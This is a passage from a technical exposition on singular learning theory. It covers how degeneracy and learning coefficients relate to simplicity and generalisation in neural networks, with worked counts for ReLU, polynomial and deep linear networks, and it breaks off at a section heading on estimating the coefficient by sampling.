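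When there are few spare units, duplicating the working unit can give a lower effective parameter count than setting the spare weights to zero. For a network with four hidden units, one input and a target of tanh(x), the largest branch fixes five weights. The count is 3.67 at the crossing where all the spare weights are zero, and 3.33 at the crossing where the spare units duplicate the working one. With one input and one output, the zero crossing has the lower count only if there are more than nine spare units.

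Kurumadani's bound for these networks assumes that the activation function is analytic, non-polynomial and zero at zero, which excludes ReLU. It also assumes that a smaller network with no duplicate units represents the target exactly, and that the observations have Gaussian noise. For the inputs, positive density around the origin is sufficient. The bound could be too high for ten inputs because the proof does not cover every place where solutions meet. With linear activations, for example, it can exceed the exact value by a third.

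Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, bounds λ for a network with h hidden units when the target is zero. For p inputs and a fixed number of outputs, the bound grows in proportion to h^(p/(p+1)), which is the square root of the width for one input and nearly the width itself for many inputs. Watanabe compares this with a network whose incoming weights are fixed at random values and only the outgoing weights are trained. That network is regular, so each outgoing weight adds one to the effective parameter count. With one input, one output and 100 units, training the incoming weights as well doubles the number of trained weights from 100 to 200 but lowers the effective count from 100 to 10.

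The theorem concerns Bayesian learning with Gaussian priors, in networks that have many more hidden units than inputs or outputs and many more data points than hidden units. Watanabe's numerical example has 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units, and the paper gives an upper bound of 13,737 on λ. This network is too narrow for the derivation, which replaces a correction factor with 1, an approximation that is accurate only for vastly wider networks. Kurumadani's formula gives an upper bound of 170,000 for the same network, still well below the 500,000 that applies when the incoming weights are fixed.

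### Rescaling and the flatness objection

ReLU networks have a continuous symmetry even when every unit is necessary. For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), so multiplying a unit's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weight by c leaves the function unchanged. This gives each unit one free direction in weight space. In the network with 10 inputs and 100 units, a function that needs every unit determines at most 1,000 of the 1,100 degrees of freedom in the weights.

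Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues used this symmetry in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (2017) to argue against the idea that flat minima explain good generalisation. Consider the network y = a·ReLU(bx) with the target ReLU(x). With positive weights, the solutions are the pairs with ab = 1, and the curvature of the loss across this curve is proportional to a² + b². The curvature at a = 10 and b = 0.1 is 50 times the curvature at a = b = 1, although both settings compute the same function and so generalise equally well. Rescaling can therefore make a minimum as sharp as one likes. The objection applies to any measure based on the size of Hessian eigenvalues, including MacKay's count. It doesn't show that sharpness is unrelated to generalisation in solutions reached by ordinary training, because the sharp examples come from deliberate rescaling.

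The learning coefficient avoids this problem because smooth changes of coordinates leave it unchanged. For a unit with ten incoming weights and one outgoing weight, multiplying the incoming weights by a fixed c and dividing the outgoing weight by c multiplies low-loss volumes by c¹⁰/c = c⁹, a constant that does not affect the exponent. But the total volume along the whole curve of solutions can be infinite, which is one reason to define V(ε) on a bounded region.

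A ReLU unit can also be redundant without any of its weights being zero. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, points out that a unit can be removed from the calculation if it outputs zero for every input and continues to do so when the weights change slightly. If all ten inputs are positive, for example, a unit with negative incoming weights always outputs zero, and all 11 of its weights are free. A two-unit function with the other 98 units in this state fixes only 20 weights, and a ten-unit function with 90 such units fixes 100. Gradient descent cannot reactivate such a unit, because the gradient is zero for all its weights.

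### Polynomial networks

For networks with the activation function zʳ, mathematicians can say much more about when a rank drop requires a redundant unit. These networks have a rescaling symmetry too: multiplying the incoming weights by c and dividing the outgoing ones by cʳ changes nothing. Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks*, study the rank of the parameter-function map, which is the number of independent ways in which small changes of the weights can change the function. They prove that the rank falls below its usual value exactly when the network has a removable unit, provided that

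r > 9(D(D − 1))^(L−1),

where L is the number of weight layers and D is the width of the widest layer after the inputs. A removable unit has zero incoming or outgoing weights, or incoming weights proportional to another unit's.

The condition on r is severe. For one hidden layer of 100 units, the power r would have to exceed 89,100. Kohn and colleagues present the theorem as a mathematical perspective on why training tends towards simpler functions, but they do not analyse training. They also assume that the loss is exactly quadratic near the solution when they link lower rank to a lower learning coefficient.

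At lower powers, the set of functions that a network can compute may have irregular points that no smaller network produces. Graziani (2026), in *Exceptional Singularities in Polynomial Neural Networks*, gives an example with two hidden layers of two units each and quadratic activations. One might expect such a point to have a lower learning coefficient. Graziani (2026), in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, proves that it does not if the rank is full at every real weight setting that computes the function. In that case

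λ = d/2 and m = 1,

where d is the number of weights minus the number of continuous symmetries. In one worked example with d = 8, three separate families of weight settings compute the same function, and λ is still 4. Like the copies of a tanh solution, separate families add volume without changing the exponent. If the rank falls to some ρ below d at an interior solution without removable units, the coefficient does drop, to at most (d + ρ)/4.

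The result assumes a bounded weight region, a positive prior, and data that are noisy observations of the polynomial's coefficients. It also assumes that the network can represent the target with weights in the interior of that region, and that no smaller network or limit of smaller networks can represent it. Full rank is guaranteed above Kohn and colleagues' threshold and for some modest networks. A network with cubic activations, ten inputs, ten hidden units and one output has 110 weights and ten rescalings, so any target meeting these conditions has an effective parameter count of 100.

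### Redundancy on the training inputs

All these results compare functions over a whole range of inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues require only that a network's outputs stay the same on the training inputs. This allows more freedom, and they identify three sources of it in networks of any depth.

One source of free weights is linear dependence among a layer's activations, the outputs of its units. Suppose some weighted sum of the activations is zero on every training input, as happens with the difference between two duplicate units. Adding any multiple of the sum's coefficients to the incoming weights of a unit in the next layer then leaves that unit's output on the training data unchanged. Each dependence therefore creates one free direction for every unit in the next layer. With 50 training examples and 100 hidden units, there are at least 50 independent dependences, so a next layer of 100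 units has at least 5,000 free directions.

These directions may affect the outputs on new inputs, where the dependence may not hold. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, reduces this risk by pushing the unused combinations towards zero. The network then becomes insensitive to kinds of variation absent from the training data.

The gradients passed back to a layer, which measure how the final outputs respond to changes in each unit's total input, can also be linearly dependent. Each dependence gives as many zero eigenvalues of the Hessian as there are units in the layer before. The simplest case is a unit with an outgoing weight of zero, since its gradient is zero and its incoming weights are free. But a zero eigenvalue does not always mean that weights are completely free. For example, they are not at the origin of the two-weight network.

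ReLU units that fire on the same training inputs add more free directions. Such a group acts as a linear map whenever it is on, so mixing its units' incoming weights and undoing the mixing in their outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged, as long as the firing pattern stays the same. A group of s units with linearly independent incoming weights has s² free directions, and rescaling is the case s = 1. For ten units with ten inputs and one output, the group's 110 weights determine only the ten coefficients of a linear function, which leaves 10² = 100 free directions. If all 100 units of the earlier example fell into ten such groups, there would be 1,000 free directions, compared with 100 from rescaling alone. When the sources overlap, each direction should be counted only once.

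Bushnaq and colleagues expect exact dependences and identical firing patterns to be uncommon in real networks, so they count approximate degeneracy at a finite tolerance. They do not claim their list is complete.

Redundancy that lowers the complexity penalty in Bayesian learning can slow gradient descent. Orhan and Pitkow trained 100 networks on CIFAR-100, each with 30 hidden layers of 128 ReLU units, varying only the random start and the order of the training batches. The ten networks that trained worst had smaller incoming weights, more similar incoming weights across units, and more linearly dependent activations than the ten that trained best. In separate experiments, adding skip connections, which carry signals past a layer, made networks less degenerate early in training and faster to train. These experiments measured mainly training accuracy, so they provide little evidence about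 whether the more degenerate networks would have generalised better at the same training loss.

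## A small network inside a larger one: why simpler functions can have more solutions

In a very small network it is possible to list every setting of the weights and count how many of them compute each function. Take two ReLU units, one input and no biases,

y = a₁ReLU(b₁x) + a₂ReLU(b₂x),

and let each of the four weights be −1, 0 or 1. There are 3⁴ = 81 settings, and between them they compute only 13 functions.

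Each unit has nine settings. In five of them a or b is zero, so the unit outputs zero for every x. The other four produce ReLU(x), −ReLU(x), ReLU(−x) and −ReLU(−x), one setting each. The network computes the zero function when both units always output zero, which happens in 5 × 5 = 25 settings, or when the two units cancel, which happens in four more. It computes ReLU(x) when one unit produces ReLU(x) and the other always outputs zero, which happens in ten settings, five for each choice of active unit. A function that needs both units has two settings if the units compute different functions, because they can be swapped, and one if they compute the same function.

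| Functions | Units needed | Settings for each | Total settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 29 | 29 |
| ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), with either sign | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| x and its absolute value, with either sign | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 2ReLU(x) and 2ReLU(−x), with either sign | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The counts differ because weights that a function does not need are free or nearly free. Computing ReLU(x) fixes both weights of one unit and only requires the other to contribute nothing to the output, whereas computing the absolute value of x fixes all four weights.

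"Simple" here means that this architecture needs few units to compute the function. ReLU(x) needs one unit, and ten of the 81 settings compute it. The straight line y = x needs both units, as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), and only two settings compute it, though most people would call the line simpler because it has no kink. If the units passed their inputs through unchanged instead of applying ReLU, 20 of the same 81 settings would compute y = x and none would compute ReLU(x).

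The function prior P(f) is the probability that randomly drawn weights compute the function f. In this network it is 29/81 for zero, 10/81 for ReLU(x) and 2/81 for y = x. Zero is the most probable single function, but a random draw gives a one-unit function more often, with probability 40/81, because there are four of them. A prior can therefore favour each simple function individually without producing the simplest functions most of the time. *A brief note on simplicity bias* makes the same point with binary strings. There are so many more mixed strings than orderly ones that a random draw may well be mixed, even if each orderly string is individually more probable.

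The share of settings that compute ReLU(x) shrinks surprisingly little as the network gets wider. It is 1/9 with one unit, 10/81 with two and 84/729 with three, so it stays between 11% and 13% while the number of settings grows 81-fold. With 100 units there are about 10⁹⁵ settings, and about 0.7% of them still compute ReLU(x). At that width y = x is almost as common, because the spare units can cancel one another in so many ways that it hardly matters whether a function needs one unit or two. Functions that need many units are still rare. For example, 20·ReLU(x) is several thousand times rarer than ReLU(x).

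### Drawing weights until they fit

The simplest learner that could use such a prior is guess-and-check. It draws all the weights at random, tests the network on the training examples, and repeats until a network fits them all. That network is one sample from a Bayesian posterior in which a perfect fit has likelihood 1 and anything else has likelihood 0.

Suppose the 81-setting network has a single training example, x = 1 with y = 1. Fourteen settings fit it. Ten compute ReLU(x), two compute x and two compute the absolute value of x. At x = −1, these functions output 0, −1 and 1 respectively. Guess-and-check returns ReLU(x) with probability 10/14, or 71%, whereas a learner that chose evenly among the three functions would return it a third of the time.

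Suppose a learner draws functions at random until one fits all n training examples, and each draw has probability p of producing the target function. The target always fits, so the learner needs at most about 1/p draws, and the candidates are drawn independently of the data. A candidate that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs fits n independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). The probability that any such candidate fits is therefore at most about e^(−εn)/p, which is small once n exceeds log(1/p)/ε by a modest margin.

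Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, turn this argument into a theorem. If p is below one half and

n > (log(1/p) + 3 log(2/δ))/ε,

then with probability at least 1 − δ the network that guess-and-check returns has an error rate below ε. The probability covers both the choice of training data and the learner's own draws, and δ has to be below one fifth. For 95% accuracy with 95% confidence, a target that turns up once in a million draws needs about 500 examples. One that turns up once in a trillion draws needs about 770.

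They also bound the share of bad solutions for a given training set. If 6 log(2/δ) replaces 3 log(2/δ), then, again with probability at least 1 − δ, networks with an error of ε or more make up less than δ of all the weight settings that fit the data. For a fixed ε, that share shrinks exponentially with the number of training examples.

The theorem holds for any way of drawing functions at random, so nothing so far is specific to neural networks. The raw number of weights does not appear in it. For a network, p has to be reasonably large for the targets that matter.

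### A narrow teacher in a wide student

To bound p, Buzaglo and colleagues assume that a narrow network, the teacher, produces the labels, and that the learner draws a wider network of the same depth, the student. Each weight takes one of Q values, including zero, and the learner draws the student's weights independently and uniformly from those values. The activation function must output zero when its input is zero. They then count the weight settings in which the student contains an exact copy of the teacher and the rest of the student is cut off.

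With one hidden layer and no biases, this is the calculation of pinned weights again. A student with 10 inputs and 100 hidden units has 120 pinned weights if the teacher has two units, so

p ≥ Q^(−120).

For a ten-unit teacher, the exponent is 200. If each weight has four possible values (two bits), guaranteeing 95% accuracy with 95% confidence requires about 3,500 examples for the two-unit teacher and 5,800 for the ten-unit one. A bound that counts all 1,100 weights would require about 30,600.

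The exponent k, the number of pinned weights, also connects these counts to the learning coefficient λ. Suppose the Q values are evenly spaced over a fixed interval, about 1/Q apart. Where the loss is quadratic, an error of 1/Q in a pinned weight raises the loss by about ε = 1/Q². Then k log Q equals (k/2) log(1/ε), and k/2 is the local learning coefficient at a solution with k curved directions and the rest flat. So pinning fewer weights raises P(f) in the discrete network and lowers λ in the continuous one. The match is closest away from the points where branches cross.

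Deeper networks are less favourable. A spare unit in one hidden layer still sends a signal to the next, and each working unit there has to ignore it by setting a weight to zero. If d_l is the student's width at layer l and t_l the teacher's, with d₀ = t₀ inputs, the bound for an ordinary fully connected network with biases is

log(1/p) ≤ log Q × the sum over layers of (t_l d_(l−1) + t_l).

Each large term multiplies the teacher's width by the student's. Buzaglo and colleagues describe the result as very roughly the geometric mean of the two networks' sizes. They get a better bound if every hidden unit also has a scale, a single number multiplying its weighted inputs, as some common normalisation methods provide. A zero scale and a zero bias then silence a spare unit completely, so nothing downstream has to ignore it. The bound becomes

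log(1/p) ≤ log Q × the sum over layers of (t_l t_(l−1) + 2d_l).

For a network with 100 inputs, two hidden layers, one output and a teacher that is 20 units wide, the formulas give these counts of pinned parameters:

| Student's width | Parameters, ordinary network | Pinned, ordinary network | Pinned, with scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,103,001 | 23,041 | 6,422 |
| 2,000 | 4,206,001 | 44,041 | 10,422 |

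Doubling the student's width almost quadruples its parameters but less than doubles either bound. The student's size still matters. In the ordinary network, doubling it has about the same effect as doubling the teacher's width to 40, because the product of the two widths dominates the bound. With scales, the bound grows only linearly with the student's width, and the teacher's size dominates once the teacher is wide enough.

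These are upper bounds on the data required, and they can be very loose because they are based on only one way of embedding a teacher network in the larger one. In the two-unit network at the start, this would include only three of the ten settings that compute ReLU(x), those in which one particular unit computes the function and the other has an outgoing weight of zero. With 100 units, the same method gives log(1/p) ≤ 111, while the true value is about 5.

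The theorem also applies only to two-class problems with independent examples and labels that the teacher gets exactly right. Buzaglo and colleagues extend it to teachers that make mistakes, but the data required then grow as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. A version for continuous weights covers networks with one hidden layer and leaky ReLU units, which pass negative inputs through at a reduced slope. It requires every training point to lie some angle away from the boundaries where the teacher's hidden units or its output change sign. Buzaglo and colleagues measured those angles on Gaussian data and found them close to the limits of numerical precision, so the bound was no better than the one for discrete weights.

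The largest assumption is that a narrow teacher exists. Buzaglo and colleagues use ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, to estimate how narrow it would have to be. For the bound to match ResNet18's 30% error, the teacher could have one eighth of that network's channels and about 241,000 parameters. For ResNet50 and an error of 25%, it could have a twentieth of the channels and about 159,000 parameters. Networks of this size could still compute complicated functions, but nobody has shown that one labels ImageNet correctly. Even if such a network exists, ordinary training might fail to find it.

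### Random formulas

Berchenko (2024), in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, reaches a similar result for logical formulas. His argument starts with the 2^(2ⁿ) yes-or-no functions of n binary variables. Most of those that agree with a small sample do no better than chance on everything else, so a learner that picked evenly among them would learn nothing. Practical learners instead construct functions from parts, and a uniformly random construction does not give a uniformly random function.

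His construction is a random tree of AND and OR gates whose leaves are variables or their negations. Let L be the number of gates in the smallest tree that computes the target. Lefmann and Savický had already proved that a random tree computes the target with probability at least ¼(1/8n)^L, however large the random trees are. The counting argument then shows that, with probability approaching 1 as n grows, guess-and-check beats any chosen accuracy A between 50% and 100% if L is at most b·s/log n. Here s is the number of examples and b is any constant below log(1/A).

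Berchenko illustrates this with a million examples of 784-pixel black-and-white images, and estimates that the target could need about 350,000 gates. That figure uses base-10 logarithms and leaves out b. With the natural logarithm used in the proof, the limit is about 16,000 gates for 90% accuracy, which is still a large formula.

Buzaglo and colleagues describe a case where simplicity bias disappears, although Berchenko concludes that the bias is universal and nearly unavoidable in over-parameterised models. The theorem about trees does not establish that conclusion for neural networks. Suppose a string of bits describes a function, and a marker ends the description. If all strings have 100 bits and the learner ignores whatever follows the marker, a 20-bit description can be padded in 2⁸⁰ ways and a 30-bit description in 2⁷⁰, about a thousand times fewer. If the learner instead draws evenly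 from the valid descriptions without padding, each description has one version and the preference for short ones disappears, although the learner can express the same functions.

They also found that the bias is weak in some networks. They sampled from the posterior of a linear model whose coefficients are each a product of several weights, using a target with a single non-zero coefficient. The model generalised little better with products of two or three weights than with single weights, and did much better only with products of more weights.

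In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) use these results to reinterpret the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias. The hypothesis is that, among weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill most of the volume. Whether a solution generalises depends on the target and the new data as well as the network, so volume alone cannot be the basic explanation. Gradient descent can still reach bad solutions that fill only a small volume, and experiments comparing gradient descent with guess-and-check have given conflicting results.

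### From volume to program length

The padded bit strings are a small version of an older idea, Solomonoff induction, in which a learner weighs all possible computer programs by how well they have predicted the data so far. The Kolmogorov complexity of a behaviour is the length of the shortest program that produces it. If a program uses only C of the T bits available to each program in the pool, the other T − C bits can be arbitrary padding, so its behaviour gets at least a 2^(−C) share of a uniform prior.

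Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, carries this reasoning over to networks. (The title's abbreviations stand for singular learning theory and algorithmic information theory, the study of program length.) He considers a Bayesian learner with a uniform prior over a box of weights, which predicts yes-or-no labels one at a time and updates after each. Choose any reference setting w\* in the box and any tolerance ε. Let C(w\*, ε) be minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of the box in which the network's log-probabilities match those of w\* to within ε, for both labels and on every possible input. Then, measured in bits,

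expected total loss over N examples ≤ C(w\*, ε) + Nε + expected total loss of w\*.

The proof starts from a Bayesian learner's total loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole sequence of labels. This probability is the average, over the prior, of the probability under each weight setting. The settings that match w\* make up a share 2^(−C) of the prior, and each gives the sequence at least 2^(−Nε) times the probability that w\* gives it. The average is therefore at least 2^(−C−Nε) times the probability under w\*, even if the other settings contribute nothing. Taking minus the logarithm gives the bound.

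In the 81-setting network, the analogous penalty with exact matching is 1.5 bits for the zero function, 3.0 for ReLU(x) and 5.3 for y = x. As a larger example, suppose the matching region fills 2^(−1000) of the box at a tolerance of 0.001. Over 100,000 examples, the learner then loses at most 1,100 bits more than w\*, or 0.011 bits per example.

Unlike Watanabe's theorems, the bound holds for any number of examples and does not require them to be independent draws from one source. It would still hold if a classifier saw outdoor photographs first and indoor ones later. However, the learner continues to receive correct labels after the change, and the bound limits only the sum of its losses. If w\* is always right and certain, a bound of 1,100 bits would still allow about 1,100 predictions no better than a coin toss, and all of them could fall on the first indoor photographs. The bound is also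 useful only if some w\* predicts both kinds of photograph well.

The volume in C(w\*, ε) resembles the low-loss volume V(ε) but is defined more strictly, because it limits the error on each possible input, while V(ε) limits only the average error over the training distribution. As ε shrinks, −log₂ V(ε) grows like λ log₂(1/ε). Bushnaq leaves open whether C(w\*, ε) grows in the same way, with its own coefficient. He expects that coefficient to be at least as large as λ, because a solution that works on all inputs also works on the training distribution.

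This links λ to program length by an analogy, which two parallel proofs support. A program's length is a fixed number of bits, whereas the number of bits needed to specify a setting of real-valued weights rises with precision, at a rate given by λ. There is no theorem showing that functions with short programs have a low λ.

Bushnaq states the requirements as two conjectures. The first is that a learner using programs predicts about as well as a learner using networks, apart from a fixed overhead for describing the network's architecture. He thinks something like this is true, since a computer with enough time and memory can simulate a network. The second is the converse, that a network predicts about as well as any program of limited running time. He thinks this is false in general, because his definition of a network includes families of polynomials, and he doubts that random polynomials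 behave like random programs.

The converse might hold for architectures that can run programs, such as transformers that write out intermediate steps. Bushnaq had hoped to prove this in an earlier sketch, *Proof idea SLT to AIT*, which he now says contains many mistakes. One obstacle, according to *From SLT to AIT*, is that unused weights tend to interfere with the computation unless they have particular values. Each weight that must have a particular value adds to the effective parameter count, so the count may be high even for a short program. The padding in a bit string doesn't interfere, because the machine never reads it.

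### Degenerate but complicated

Joar Skalse disputes the link between degeneracy and simplicity in the forum post *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. He grants that a Bayesian learner ends up favouring solutions with a low λ, but argues that a low λ has no necessary connection with a simple function, so the theory cannot explain why networks generalise from limited data. The parameter-function map and the prior determine which functions a learner prefers, and singular learning theory makes few assumptions about either.

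Skalse's example is a learner with 15 weights that computes polynomials of degree four. The constant term is a single weight, the coefficient of x is a product of two weights, and so on up to the coefficient of x⁴, which is a product of five. He argues that high-degree solutions have more directions in which the weights can move freely, so the learner should be biased towards needlessly complicated polynomials.

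A calculation does not support this example. To recover a target polynomial from ample data, the learner must get five coefficients right. Each contributes 1/2 to λ, whether its correct value is 0 or 1 and regardless of how many weights are multiplied to produce it. The targets 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ therefore all have λ = 5/2. Only the multiplicity m favours low degrees, with m = 11 for the constant 1 and m = 7 for x⁴, because a product of many weights can be zero in more ways.

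The objection itself is sound, and a network with one weight is enough to show it. Let

y = (1 − u²)g(x),

where g is a fixed function as complicated as one likes, for instance a table of a million random digits. If the target is g, the solution is u = 0. The excess loss is proportional to u⁴, so λ = 1/4. If the target is zero, the solutions are u = 1 and u = −1. The loss is proportional to (1 − u²)², which is an ordinary bowl around each solution, so λ = 1/2. The complicated function has an effective parameter count of one half and the zero function has a count of 1.

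The volumes are consistent with this. If u is uniform on an interval that reaches a little beyond −1 and 1, the factor 1 − u² is within 0.01 of 1 on a length of 0.2, and within 0.01 of 0 on a length of 0.02. A random draw is therefore ten times as likely to land that close to g as that close to zero. If u is restricted to the range from −1 to 1, replacing 1 − u² with u² gives a network that computes the same functions, g multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1, but now zero has λ = 1/4 and g has λ = 1/2. So the ranking depends on how the weights produce the functions, not on how complicated the functions are.

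Watanabe's theorem about generalisation still holds in this example. The Bayesian learner's expected excess loss is about 1/(4n) when the target is g and about 1/(2n) when it is zero. The learner therefore predicts better when the target is g, the more degenerate function, even though zero is simpler.

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on singular learning theory, accepted most of this in his replies to the post. Kolmogorov complexity is an absolute measure of the information needed to specify a function. As Murfet describes it, λ is relative to a model and measures the information needed to refine an almost correct setting of that model's weights as data arrive. In some models, a complicated function can take less information to refine than a simple one. He expects the two measures to be related but not the same.

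Murfet then divides the puzzle of generalisation in two. One problem is how a model with far more weights than data can generalise at all, when criteria such as BIC suggest it cannot. He thinks singular learning theory comes close to solving this, subject to doubts about the infinite-data limit, the gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent, and the technical conditions. The other problem is why neural networks in particular generalise on natural data, and there he says existing results are far from an answer. What the theory offers is a reduction. The expected loss of a network drawn from the posterior is about

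L₀ + (λ + ν)/n,

where L₀ is the loss at the solution and ν, the singular fluctuation, reflects how much the loss varies across the posterior. One can then ask why networks trained on natural data have low values of L₀, λ and ν.

Skalse replied that this was his criticism, put better than he had put it himself. He also agreed that his polynomial learner is pathological, and that a low λ is almost certainly correlated with simplicity in neural networks. The remaining disagreement was about where to look for an explanation. Skalse would study the parameter-function map. He claims that P(f) is roughly 2^(−K), where K is the Kolmogorov complexity of f, and that SGD behaves approximately like random sampling from the parameter settings that fit the data. Given those two claims, he considers λ unnecessary.

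The guess-and-check theorems partly support him, since they work with P(f) directly and need no infinite-data limit. But they establish a much weaker result than the 2^(−K) claim, because a narrow teacher is simple in only one specific sense, and a function with a short program may need a wide or deep network.

### A property of architectures

Whether simpler functions have more solutions therefore depends on the architecture, and has to be proved or measured for each one. Buzaglo and colleagues proved it for narrow teachers. Researchers have also measured P(f) directly by sampling random networks on small logical tasks, and found a strong bias towards simple functions. But the bias can vanish even within a single family of networks. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) proves that the function prior becomes uniform in a fully chaotic limit, where layers amplify small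 differences between inputs. Practical training does not typically use the activation functions and initial weights that produce this regime.

A network's tendency towards simple functions can also be too strong to be useful. Berchenko considers deep ReLU networks without biases, in which a layer that outputs only zeros makes every later layer output zeros too. With two units per layer and weights that are equally likely to be positive or negative, each layer after the first has at least a 1/16 chance of outputting only zeros for a given input. After 100 such layers, the chance that the output is still nonzero is at most 0.2%. Nearly every random setting of the weights then computes zero, so guess-and-check would take very long to fit any other function.

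A bias towards simple functions helps only if the target is simple in the same sense. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) treats this as a separate step that explanations of generalisation often assume. In the 81-setting network with the single example x = 1, y = 1, the bias raises the chance of choosing ReLU(x) from one third to 71%. If the true function is y = x, the same bias lowers the chance of choosing it from one third to 14%. Larger networks can go wrong in a similar way when they learn a simple shortcut that works on the training sample but fails elsewhere.

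## Deep linear networks: exact counts and a test of the estimator

A deep linear network is a neural network without activation functions. With two layers of weights it computes

y = BAx,

where A and B are matrices of weights. The product BA is itself a single matrix, so the network can only compute linear maps, however many layers it has. Its learning coefficient is still far from trivial, and mathematicians have an exact formula for it at any depth and width. That makes these networks a good place to compare degeneracy with simplicity, and to test the sampling method that researchers use where no formula exists.

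### Why the loss is singular

The loss depends on the weights only through the product BA. If G is any invertible matrix, replacing A with GA and B with BG⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged. In a 10-10-10 network (ten inputs, ten hidden units and ten outputs), G has 100 entries, so 100 of the 200 weights are redundant at every solution.

A second source of degeneracy depends on the target. Small changes dA and dB alter the product by dB·A + B·dA to first order, and *Pure and Spurious Critical Points* (2019) gives the corresponding formula for any number of layers. If A and B both have less than full rank, some changes to the product are impossible at this order. When both matrices are zero, no small change alters the product to first order, and the loss for a zero target rises only with the fourth power of the distance from that point. With one input, one hidden unit and one output, this loss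 is again a²b².

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent combinations of the inputs that affect its output, which makes it a natural measure of simplicity here. With ten inputs, a rank-0 matrix uses none of these combinations, a rank-2 matrix uses two, and a rank-10 matrix uses all ten.

### The two-layer formula

Statisticians call the two-layer model reduced-rank regression, because a narrow hidden layer limits the rank of the map. Aoyagi and Watanabe derived its learning coefficient in 2005 for every combination of widths and true rank. Let the network have p inputs, h hidden units and q outputs, and let the target have rank r. In the main case,

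λ = [2(h + r)(p + q) + 2pq − (h + r)² − p² − q²]/8,

with an extra 1/8 if p + q + h + r is odd. This case applies when none of the spare widths p − r, h − r and q − r exceeds the sum of the other two. Otherwise 2λ is r(p + q − r) plus the product of the two smaller spare widths.

For the 10-10-10 network with a target of rank 0, the bracket is 400 + 200 − 300 = 300, so λ = 37.5 and the effective parameter count is 75. With rank 2, the bracket is 336, λ = 42 and the count is 84. With rank 10, the bracket is 400, λ = 50 and the count is 100. A single 10 × 10 matrix can compute exactly the same maps, but it is a regular model with a count of 100 for every target. In the 10-10-10 network, simpler, lower-rank targets have more degenerate solutions, and a Bayesian learner generalises better on them. With 10,000 data points, its expected excess loss is about 0.0038 for rank 0, 0.0042 for rank 2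 and 0.0050 for rank 10, compared with 0.0050 for the single matrix at every rank.

λ is awkward to use for choosing a model because it depends on the target. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, point out that the penalty for a candidate rank depends on the true rank, which is what the statistician is trying to find.

### Why a rank-2 map costs 84

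The formula has a simple geometric meaning. In *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024) proved that 2λ equals the number of weights pinned on the largest branch of a deep linear network's solution set. Unlike in the one-input tanh network, crossings between branches do not lower the count further, so Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi call linear networks "mildly singular".

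We can therefore find the count by counting conditions. Take the zero target, so that BA = 0, and suppose A has rank k. A 10 × 10 matrix of rank k satisfies (10 − k)² independent conditions. B must then send every vector that A can produce to zero. Those vectors fill k dimensions and each dimension costs ten conditions, so the total is

(10 − k)² + 10k.

The number of independent constraints on the weights is 100 when k is 0 or 10, and it reaches its minimum of 75 at k = 5. On this largest branch, A maps half of the input directions to zero, and B maps the half of the hidden space that A can reach to zero. Setting all of B to zero also makes BA zero but imposes 25 more constraints.

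A rank-2 target uses two dimensions of the hidden layer, and specifying a rank-2 map takes 2 × (10 + 10 − 2) = 36 numbers. The remaining eight input, eight hidden and eight output dimensions form an 8-8-8 network that must compute zero. This imposes (8 − k)² + 8k conditions, where k is the rank of that network's first weight matrix. The minimum is 48, at k = 4, which brings the total to 84.

So 2λ can exceed the length of the shortest description of the function. Someone who already knows that the rank is 2 can describe the map with 36 numbers, but the network can also compute maps of higher rank arbitrarily close to the target, and the data have to rule these out. This adds 64 to the count for a single matrix and 48 for the 10-10-10 network. It adds nothing for a 10-2-10 network, which cannot exceed rank 2, so the count there is 36, although the network has 40 weights. Widening the hidden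 layer raises the count for the same map, and from 18 hidden units onwards it is 100, as for a single matrix.

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi also found that, for a zero target, the effective parameter count does not depend on the order of the layer widths. A network with widths of 10, 20 and 30 has 500, 800 or 900 weights, depending on which width is in the middle, but its effective parameter count is 200 in every case. They call the result surprising and know of no elementary proof.

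### More layers

In 2024 Aoyagi extended the exact formula to any number of layers. Subtract the true rank r from every layer width, including the inputs and outputs, to get the spare widths. The formula uses only the ℓ + 1 smallest of these, where ℓ is chosen so that each width in the group is at most S/ℓ and each width outside it is larger. Here S is the sum of the widths in the group and Q is the sum of their squares. If a is the remainder when S is divided by ℓ, then

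2λ = r(p + q − r) + S²/(2ℓ) − Q/2 + a(ℓ − a)/(2ℓ).

The multiplicity m is a(ℓ − a) + 1. Layers wider than S/ℓ do not affect the count, however many weights they add. If the layers have biases, the count rises by one for each output.

Applied to networks in which every layer is ten units wide, the formula gives these counts:

| Weight matrices | Weights | Rank 0 | Rank 2 | Rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
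| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 75 | 84 | 100 |
| 3 | 300 | 67 | 79 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 55 | 72 | 100 |

Depth lowers the count for low-rank maps and leaves it unchanged for full-rank maps, so deeper networks have a stronger Bayesian preference for low rank. Beyond ten matrices, the counts in the table stop changing, and the count for the rank-2 map is still twice the 36 numbers needed to specify it.

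### Estimating λ by sampling

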